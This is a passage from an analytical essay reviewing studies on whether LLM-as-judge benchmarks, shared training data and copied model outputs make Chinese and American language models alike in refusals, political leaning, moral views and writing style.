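This gives developers no reason to make a model refuse more, because both judges still score an ethical refusal well below an ordinary answer. A model tuned to GPT-4o's verdicts should therefore learn to refuse less, though the incentive is weaker than it would be with Arena voters. The incentive is small in either case. If a model declines 3% of requests on ethical grounds, replacing the voters with GPT-4o raises its overall win rate by about 0.4 points. Llama is similarly lenient toward ethical refusals, so it is hard to call this norm specific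 to OpenAI.

### What refusals cost a developer

Votes on a website may not predict what people do when they use a model for their own purposes. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured behaviour by checking whether users kept writing after a refusal. Developers can rarely run a proper experiment on this, because they would have to answer risky requests on purpose. Kireyev used existing logs instead. Because models generate text with some randomness, the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer an almost identical one, so the logs contain something close to an experiment.

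He used two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept the requests that a moderation tool had flagged as at least slightly risky. For the conversations in which the model refused, he estimated

effect = P(user writes again after the refusal) − P(user would have written again after an answer)

The second probability has to come from similar conversations in which the model answered. If 40% of users write again after a refusal and 50% would have done so after an answer, the effect of the refusal is −10 percentage points.

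Some of the 15 models appeared in more than one set of conversations, which made 19 cases, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, refusals drove users away, by between 2.9 points for GPT-4o in one set of conversations and 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six, including Meta's Llama-13B without any assistant training (+0.3) and GPT-4.1-mini (−0.2), showed no clear effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a positive estimate of 8.2 points, but with a margin of error from −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev attributes the positive estimate to persistent users who tried the same request again.

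The method fails if an unmeasured feature of the request, such as a phrase typical of attempts to trick the model, affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues. It also covers only the next message, not whether the user comes back the following day. Still, the results point in the same direction as the Arena votes, and they suggest that how much refusals discourage users from continuing depends a good deal on the model and its users. A company with a popular chat service can see this effect in its own logs, so its commercial interest in fewer refusals is likely to matter more than a fraction of a point on AlpacaEval.

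### How judges read political answers

Refusals are a crude measure of values, because a model that answers every request can still take sides. *PoliticsBench*, by Khetan and Khetan (2026), tests a model in 20 role-played situations, on subjects such as a workplace union drive or free healthcare. Each has four stages, with growing pressure to commit to a position. In one, the model advises a daughter who captains a sports team and is afraid to say she finds a rule about gender unfair.

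Three model judges then rate how strongly each answer expresses ten traits, five associated with the left, such as egalitarianism, and five with the right, such as respect for tradition. The weighted ratings give a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Khetan and Khetan chose Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because their early tests had placed these models on the right, on the left and near the middle, respectively.

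Three control answers were written to check the judges. On average, the judges gave the clearly left-wing answer +50.1, the clearly right-wing one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. They can evidently tell left from right, and they agree closely with one another, but they placed the balanced answer too far left, since it should have scored about zero. The trait list may explain part of this error, because it counts openness as a left-wing trait and a balanced answer can easily sound open-minded. The particular wording may also matter, since there was only one control answer of each kind.

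Khetan and Khetan write that the judges "strongly penalize right responses", which is misleading. A score of −62.3 means that the judges found the answer very right-wing, not that they thought it was bad. A leaderboard judge decides which answer is better, and this test doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini would give a worse grade to a well-argued conservative answer. Testing that would require showing a judge pairs of equally good answers from opposite political sides and counting its choices. A closer precedent is Fulay and colleagues (2024), who, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), found political bias in the rewards that reward models assign but did not settle where it came from.

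The scores for the tested models are still of some interest:

| Model | Developer | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | +38.6 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | +37.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT | OpenAI | +29.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini | Google | +28.4 | 15.8 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | Alibaba | +26.1 | 17.0 |
| Qwen, base | Alibaba | +25.7 | 8.2 |
| Claude | Anthropic | +24.8 | 13.0 |
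| Grok | xAI | −7.8 | 30.8 |

Seven of the eight models lean left by 9 to 23 points when measured from the balanced control answer instead of from zero. The Chinese models fall among the American ones, and the one model outside that range is American. With 20 situations, the margins of error are several points, so the order of the seven means little.

The two Qwen models' scores differ by just 0.4 points, although only one of the models went through post-training. If post-training had given Qwen a judge's political lean, the scores should have differed more. This suggests that at least some of the resemblance existed before any judge scored an answer, but the evidence is one pair of models on one test, and role play may bring out whatever the model absorbed from ordinary text.

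### Where a model's positions come from

Bhatia and colleagues followed the process more closely by testing models repeatedly while they trained them. They chose 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", from a collection written by people in 75 countries. A model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The averages are what the researchers call the model's value on that topic, and

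drift = average probability of a stance after training − average probability before

If the neutral share rises from 0.40 to 0.78, for example, the drift towards neutrality is 0.38.

The researchers first trained the models on example conversations from two popular collections. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca consists of artificial tasks, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. A small Llama model trained on WildChat drifted 0.38 towards neutrality on immigration, mostly within the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca barely changed in neutrality (0.01) but drifted 0.15 towards support. Neither collection was meant to teach values, but the models apparently copied the stance of the answers while learning how to answer.

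The next stage resembles tuning to a judge. The researchers trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers from UltraFeedback, whose preferences came from GPT-4, according to Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They compared three methods. PPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO skips the reward model and directly makes the better answer more probable relative to the starting model. SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model, and its training signal weakens once the better answer leads by a fixed margin.

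| Drift towards support | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That fits some of the figures, but 0.27 is nearly twice the drift of 0.15 that they present as an effect of Alpaca. The neutral share also fell in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.24. GPT-4's preferences therefore seem to have made the models more likely to take sides, though one might expect the opposite from a judge that favours diplomatic answers. The support may be a by-product of a more agreeable or more direct style, since the two answers in most UltraFeedback pairs differed in length, tone or wording but hardly at all in stance. If so, this is an example of the indirect route, and in places its effect was larger than the formula with its invented correlations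 would suggest.

To test preferences that do concern values, the researchers had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B write two answers to each of 9,453 requests, one for and one against a position, and labelled the supportive answer as better. On immigration, DPO moved the small Llama model 0.53 towards support and SimPO moved it 0.15, while PPO didn't move it at all. PPO had more effect when the penalty for drift was weaker. A judge that consistently favours one political position could thus change a model a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the training algorithm and drift penalty the developer chooses. None of the judged benchmarks comes close to supplying thousands of political comparisons.

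### Whose opinions the models move towards

Ryan and colleagues compared finished assistants with the raw models underneath them. Three of their four assistants (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr) had learned from GPT-4's preferences, and the fourth, Llama 2 Chat, from those of people. The test was 245 survey questions that representative samples in seven countries had also answered. For every model they calculated how closely its spread of answers matched each country's, then subtracted that from its match with the United States. The figures for Llama 2 are

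| Country compared with the United States | Raw Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.4 points closer to the US | 3.1 points closer to the US |
| Jordan | 0.3 points closer to the US | 4.5 points closer to the US |
| Nigeria | 2.5 points closer to Nigeria | 3.5 points closer to the US |

The other assistants followed similar trends, and none moved clearly relative to Germany or Australia. So assistant training seems to shift opinions a few points in a roughly Western direction. The shift relative to China was the smallest of the three. But the figures in the table are for the one assistant trained on human feedback. If people's preferences and GPT-4's both produce this shift, a GPT-4 judge isn't needed to explain it. For Llama 2 Chat, Ryan and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of training on example conversations from that of training on preferences, because Meta never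 released the intermediate model.

A second experiment tested whether a reward model's bias passes to the model trained on its scores. The researchers collected 554 questions from Reddit about countries, such as which one has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score answers that named each of 181 countries. The resulting ranking closely matched how Americans rated the same countries in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023. But Starling, after training on the reward model's scores, hardly shared this ranking. Its preferences stayed close to those of Mistral, the base model it started from.

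Ryan and colleagues infer that a reward model doesn't pass on its opinions to the model it trains on subjects absent from the training prompts. The inference rests on a single case, Starling, whose preferences they measured by the probability it assigned to each answer, not by what it wrote. If the finding holds more widely, it weakens the claim that shared benchmarks spread values. GPT-4 might have strong political opinions and still not pass them on through Arena-Hard, because nobody asks for them there.

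### What the starting model contributes

The reward model's values may not come from the preference data either. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian and colleagues tested how much of the original remains. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for every word in the vocabulary. One developer had trained two of these reward models on the same preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest rewards to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

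The pattern held for ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference before any assistant training.

They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on identical preference data, a small-scale test of the homogenization claim. The two became more alike, with Llama's rewards rising for words like "families" and Gemma's for words like "choice". But with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and never closed. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In a smaller follow-up with Alibaba's Qwen, even 100,000 weren't enough to close Qwen's gap with either Llama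 or Gemma.

The models don't divide by country in their one-word answers. Qwen, the Chinese model, favoured words about relationships even more than Gemma did, which places Gemma, an American model, between Qwen and the other American model. However, one-word answers are a limited measure of values, and "freedom" and "love" aren't really opposing political programmes.

### Reconciling the results

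Bhatia and colleagues conclude that example conversations largely set a model's values, whereas Christian and colleagues trace them to the raw model and find them hard to remove. The conclusions conflict partly because the methods differ. Bhatia and colleagues leave out the raw model's training and study positions in full answers, while Christian and colleagues study single words and reward models. The results are also compatible if later training changes a model's positions mainly on subjects that the training data cover. WildChat and Alpaca contain answers related to immigration, and positions on immigration changed. Starling's training apparently contained little about which countries are best, and the raw model's preferences remained.

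Researchers trained models on GPT-4's preferences in the UltraFeedback experiments and for three of Ryan's four assistants, so they have partly tested how a GPT-4 judge affects a model's opinions. No one in these studies tuned a model to raise its MT-Bench, AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard score and then measured its opinions. The UltraFeedback experiments are a fair substitute for studying developers who train on GPT-4's verdicts, but a poor one for studying those who only consult a leaderboard before a release.

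When Bhatia and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models on the WildChat conversations, both ended up giving mostly neutral answers about immigration, as GPT-3.5 had. This is the clearest case of a Chinese and an American model acquiring the same norm, and it didn't involve an AI judge. A leaderboard could contribute to this only by encouraging developers to collect more of OpenAI's answers, which they had plenty of other reasons to do.

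## What the likeness of Chinese and American models shows

If developers in China and the United States had tuned their models to the same judges, the models should resemble one another. Many do, but learning from the same websites or copying each other's answers would also make them similar. Two models can describe a phone case in the same words and disagree about abortion, so similar wording and similar values need separate evidence.

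### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations that Bhatia and colleagues also used. They gave 100 of these, such as requests for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page, to more than 70 models. The main results cover 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times.

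To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model from OpenAI. It turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two answers with vectors a and b,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated.

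When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o, so by this measure it was almost as similar to an American model as to another Chinese one. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

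OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models also tended to resemble other companies' models more than most models did. If every developer had been tuning its models to produce answers that GPT-4 rated highly, that would explain the result for OpenAI's models but not for Qwen. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear because developers keep the details of training private. They suggest shared data or training on text written by other models, but they didn't test whether AI judges contributed.

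They did test how well judges score answers to requests that have many good answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 human verdicts on each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges, including GPT-4o. The scores matched human judgments much less closely when people thought the answers were about equally good, or when people disagreed.

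Part of this drop is arithmetic, because even a good judge will have a low correlation with people's average ratings if those ratings hardly differ within a group of answers. But the result does suggest one way judges could reduce variety. Suppose 13 of 25 people prefer one metaphor for time and 12 prefer another. If two developers trained their models with a reward model that always scored the first metaphor higher, both models would stop using the second.

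### What survives the re-evaluation

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang's team had compared it with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. The team describes this as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

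Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, in response to the same request. They used the original team's data, from 43 models, and sorted the answers by idea using the geometry of the vectors and, separately, a language model that read the texts. Typical pairs of answers with different ideas still had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

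| Pairs of answers | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by geometry) | 32% |
| Same request, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 61% |

A real effect remains, since the original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. However, the 61% comes from single models repeating themselves, so it is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek's models resemble OpenAI's. A better comparison is between the 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o and the floor of about 0.7 for answers with different ideas. The two models exceed that floor by about 0.1, rather than the 0.6 or 0.7 that the original comparison suggests. This difference is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different sets of requests and models.

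The most famous example in *Artificial Hivemind* also needs correcting. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, but only the river was common. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

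In a sense this makes the models look even more uniform, but people may be just as uniform. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a model that uses it constantly may be accurately reflecting human writing. Nobody has a good human baseline yet. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

### Similar ideas in different formats

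The similarity score is also a poor measure of the features that judges reward. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and form. An embedding score had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning but only 0.14 with the ratings for form, and the weaker correlation could be due to chance. Two answers can get a high similarity score even if one is a short paragraph and the other is full of headings.

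They therefore compared 18 models on 25 separate features. The models included several versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, one DeepSeek model, and American models from Google, OpenAI, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI. For each feature, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average difference between two answers from one model to the same request. D_inter is the average difference between answers from two different models to the same request, and D_random is the average difference between answers picked at random from all models and requests. N is 1 if different models are as alike as one model is to itself, and 0 if they are no more alike than random answers. For headings, D_intra is 0.080, D_inter is 0.404 and D_random is 0.507, so N is (0.507 − 0.404) / (0.507 − 0.080), or 0.24.

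| Feature | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.91 |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Whether the answer uses lists | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Whether it uses bold type or other emphasis | 0.36 |
| Whether it uses headings | 0.24 |
| How it opens | 0.12 |
| How it closes | 0.10 |

The way Chinese and American models differ fits poorly with the theory that leaderboards spread a common style. Judges reward length, formatting and a friendly manner, so tuning to the same judges should have made the models alike in these respects first. Instead, the models differ most in these features, apart from their use of lists, while they agree on what to say.

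The trend over time also counts against the theory. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, but differences between models grew on 14 of 21.

The leaderboards could still have had an effect before 2024, or one that faded as developers turned to tests with checkable answers. The averages also cover all 153 pairs of models, so a Chinese and an American model could have moved closer while others moved apart. But Chinese and American models use very different headings, openings and closings, which counts against the idea that judged benchmarks are now giving them the same style.

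### Comparisons of moral views

The most direct comparison of values is in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025). Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that people in both countries had already answered. One has 36 statements about moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and respect for authority. The other has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions like divorce or euthanasia are ever justifiable. Each model answered every question 20 times in each language.

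The researchers adjusted the answers to remove any general habit of giving high or low ratings, then measured how similar each model's pattern of answers was to each person's. All 20 models were more similar to the Americans, by an average of about 0.30 on the World Values questions. In their regression, the gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, so a model's country of origin made very little difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, didn't close the gap.

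Much of the lean came from a few topics. The models and the American participants gave much more weight to care than the Chinese participants did. They were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment. The Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American models were.

"American values" may be too strong a label. On the moral foundations survey, even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, presumably because opinions varied more within the Chinese group. But the models leaned much further toward the Americans, so this effect can't explain all of their lean. An earlier comparison led by Xuelin Liu, which Haslett and colleagues discuss, found that two Chinese models were more collectivist than two American ones, but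 its human sample was only 30 Chinese students.

*Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) also reports that, in dilemmas between two good things, both Chinese and Western models tended to choose truth over loyalty, the long term over the short term, and the community over the individual. The preference for community isn't obviously American, so models can share a value that didn't come from American opinion.

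The models' views are not identical, however. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying an exam answer or an employee joking with competitors about his own company. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, most models judged breaches of care and fairness more harshly, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently.

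Within that shared lean, models from the same company clustered together, and OpenAI's newer models formed a group of their own. The two DeepSeek models, like those from Meta and xAI, were closer to the human average than the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were. One of the two, DeepSeek-V3, therefore didn't share OpenAI's moral profile, even though its answers had a similarity of 0.81 to GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that models can be alike in wording without being alike in values.

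Kirgis had a fairly small sample and could not tell which stage of training produced the differences. His study does not contradict the one by Haslett and colleagues, who asked whether models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people. Models can all lean the same way and still differ from company to company. A shared GPT-4 judge might explain the lean, but only if it did not remove the differences between companies.

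### Chinese content rules

Since 2023, according to Haslett and colleagues, the Chinese government has required Chinese developers to align their models with "socialist core values". American developers do not have to meet this requirement, so it should make Chinese models resemble each other and differ from American ones, at least on subjects the government cares about. The survey results suggest that the requirement has not given Chinese models typically Chinese views on divorce or sex.

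The effect of China's content rules may be narrow. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how DeepSeek and four Western models rated the acceptability of various actions. DeepSeek differed most from the Western models on Mandarin scenes involving institutions, such as official corruption. The gap did not appear in the same way for other scenes in Mandarin or for institutional scenes in English. The paper attributes the gap to political content moderation but calls its analysis exploratory. Because the study tested only one Chinese model, it can't separate the effect of the rules from DeepSeek's own choices.

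If they are right, a study that averages over many subjects, or uses only English questions, could miss the effect of the rules. Shared influences could make Chinese and American models alike on most questions while the rules keep them different on a few. Finding that the models differ on Chinese politics would therefore be weak evidence against the leaderboard theory.

### Four rival explanations

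Models may be alike because they learned from much of the same text before any assistant training. About half of the text on the web is in English, by an estimate that Haslett and colleagues cite, and developers everywhere need as much text as they can get. The best evidence comes from Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, who asked raw models for metaphors. Raw models don't follow instructions, so the researchers started the text with a cheerful offer of help and the beginning of a metaphor, and let the model continue. These were the most common comparisons in 100 attempts per topic:

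| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | OLMo 3 7B (Allen Institute) | Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

The Chinese model agrees with at least one American model on three of the five topics, although no judge has scored any of these models' answers. The metaphors were more varied with a plainer opening and no offer of help, so assistant training may mostly bring out existing habits. The study covers only five topics and small models. The text that raw models learn from may also now contain much chatbot writing, which Fortier and colleagues suggest as a reason Qwen3 needed so little prompting. In that case, some of the likeness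 would come from other models' outputs.

Of the possible explanations, training directly on other models' outputs has the clearest causal evidence. Small Llama and Qwen models both became mostly neutral on immigration after training on GPT-3.5's conversations, and Li and colleagues could usually tell from a student model's answers which teacher it had learned from. Besides Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese companies, OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on output from GPT models, and there are anecdotal reports of DeepSeek's model identifying itself as GPT-4. Models copy some things less readily than others, though. Fortier and colleagues trained a raw Llama model on data that included a single example comparing time to a sandwich, and the model went on writing about rivers. It adopted an implausible metaphor only after five to seven copies, whereas one example was enough to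 reinforce a metaphor it already favoured.

Developers also reuse the same preference datasets. Christian and colleagues showed that two reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, became more alike when trained on identical preference data. This explanation is the hardest to separate from the leaderboard theory, because GPT-4 made the judgments in popular datasets like UltraFeedback. The same judge would then be influencing models through a downloaded dataset instead of a ranking. Preference training may affect ideas less than form. In four models whose developers published every stage of training, Fortier and colleagues found that answers were already highly repetitive after training on example conversations, and that preference training and reinforcement learning added only a little. Qiu and colleagues found that a model's formatting habits also emerged during training on example conversations,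 but that preference training then changed some of them.

Chinese and American models may be alike simply because people in both countries like the same things and companies listen to their users. Arena's voters prefer longer answers, and Llama 2 Chat's answers moved closer to American opinion after it was trained on people's preferences, without a model judge. This explains clear, polite answers better than it explains moral views. Chinese and American participants disagreed about care, sex and punishment in the surveys, so shared opinions can't explain why Chinese models' answers are closer to the Americans'. Tastes in answers may differ too, since one of Nvidia's reward models predicted Chinese annotators' choices barely better than chance.

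### Observations that could separate the explanations

If leaderboards make models alike, models should be more alike when their developers put more effort into judged benchmarks. Published comparisons of models don't include that effort, and companies have little reason to disclose it. Researchers could partly test the idea with Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, one of which Meta tuned for Chatbot Arena, by checking whether the tuned version's answers were closer to those of leading Chinese models than the standard version's were. But Chatbot Arena relies on human votes, so this wouldn't show the effect of using GPT-4 as a judge. And if the developers who care most about AlpacaEval also train on the most text from GPT-4, a link between effort and likeness could come from the training text instead of the leaderboard.

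A change of judge would be more informative. If the organisers of a popular benchmark replaced GPT-4 with Claude, models released afterwards should move towards what Claude rates highly, while the web text available to their developers would stay much the same. But judges often agree. The three judges that Khetan and Khetan used had different political leans, yet their ratings agreed at 0.84 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If judges agree as closely about quality as these did about politics, replacing one with another would leave little to detect. Elganayni and colleagues found, on a small scale, that changing the grader altered the instructions their models ended up with. No comparable study follows released models through a change of judge.

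Researchers can also compare finished chat models with the raw models underneath them:

extra convergence = likeness of two chat models − likeness of their raw models

If the likeness comes entirely from web text, finished models should be about as alike as raw ones. Goel and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. They found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and that this trend is steeper among chat models than among raw ones. They suggest that this is because developers use similar example conversations. Their data concern errors on exam questions, and they didn't separate Chinese from American models. On politics, Khetan and Khetan's raw and finished Qwen models had nearly the same score, which favours web text as the source. Even if finished models were clearly more alike than raw ones, the cause could be copied outputs, reused preferences, human taste or model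 judges, since all four act after the raw model is trained.

The decisive test would be an experiment that varies only the judge. Researchers could take a Chinese and an American raw model, train one copy of each with GPT-4's verdicts and another copy of each with Claude's, and keep everything else the same. Then

judge effect = average likeness of the Chinese and American copies with the same judge − average likeness of those with different judges

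Suppose the Chinese and American copies have a similarity of 0.80 when GPT-4 judged both, 0.78 when Claude judged both, and 0.76 when they had different judges. The judge effect is the average for shared judges, 0.79, minus 0.76, or 0.03. The researchers could then repeat the calculation with answers to moral questions to see whether sharing a judge had made the models' values more similar as well as their style.

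Parts of this experiment have been done. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trained the same model on preferences from GPT-4o and, separately, on preferences from its own judge, which ran a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each request. The model trained on its own judge's preferences scored higher on AlignBench. The experiment with three sources of reward for Qwen3-8B had a similar design. Both teams measured how high the models scored, but not whether the models' answers or moral views had become more alike. Measuring that would have required only another set of questions, so the missing evidence should not be very hard to get.

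### When two models agree

People sometimes ask a second model to check the first. How much the second opinion adds depends on what the models have in common, even for a Chinese and an American model, which look like an ideal pair because rival companies in rival countries built them.

Suppose a publisher has two drafts of a leaflet, A and B, and wants to know which one readers will prefer. Before asking anyone, the publisher thinks each is equally likely. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's model each predict readers' preferences correctly 80% of the time, and both choose A. Let c be the share of cases in which the two models follow a taste they both learned from the same source, so that they are right or wrong together. In the remaining cases they judge independently. Then

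P(both choose A | readers prefer A) = c × 0.8 + (1 − c) × 0.8²

P(both choose A | readers prefer B) = c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.2²

Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives the chance that readers really do prefer A:

| Share of cases with a common influence (c) | Chance that readers prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 1 | 80% |

One model alone gives 80%. An independent second opinion raises this to 94%, but only to 86% if the models share an influence in half of the cases. If they always share it, the second opinion adds nothing and the publisher is left with 80%.

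In this example, c equals CAPA, the measure Goel and colleagues use for shared mistakes. The publisher could therefore estimate c by having both models judge pairs of older leaflets for which readers' preferences are known. This would be a better check on independence than the nationality of the companies. The test has to use leaflets rather than, for example, chemistry questions, because a leaderboard that led both models to favor bullet points would make them less independent as judges of leaflets without affecting their answers about chemistry.

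Adding models doesn't necessarily help. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may offer little real variety if its members share training data and methods. A panel of Chinese and American judges could also agree unanimously on a question that divides people evenly, since judges are least reliable on such questions.

Moral questions usually have no reference answer to check against, and agreement between models is easy to misread. If Qwen and GPT-4o both produce the answer that hitting children is wrong, this isn't evidence that Chinese and American people agree about it. In the World Values Survey, Chinese participants found corporal punishment more justifiable than Americans did.

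Agreement between two models is stronger evidence when the known influences on them favor different answers. For example, DeepSeek has to follow content rules that OpenAI doesn't, so it would be more significant if DeepSeek's model, asked in Mandarin about a corrupt official, gave the same verdict as GPT-4o. Even then, both models may have learned that verdict from the same web pages.
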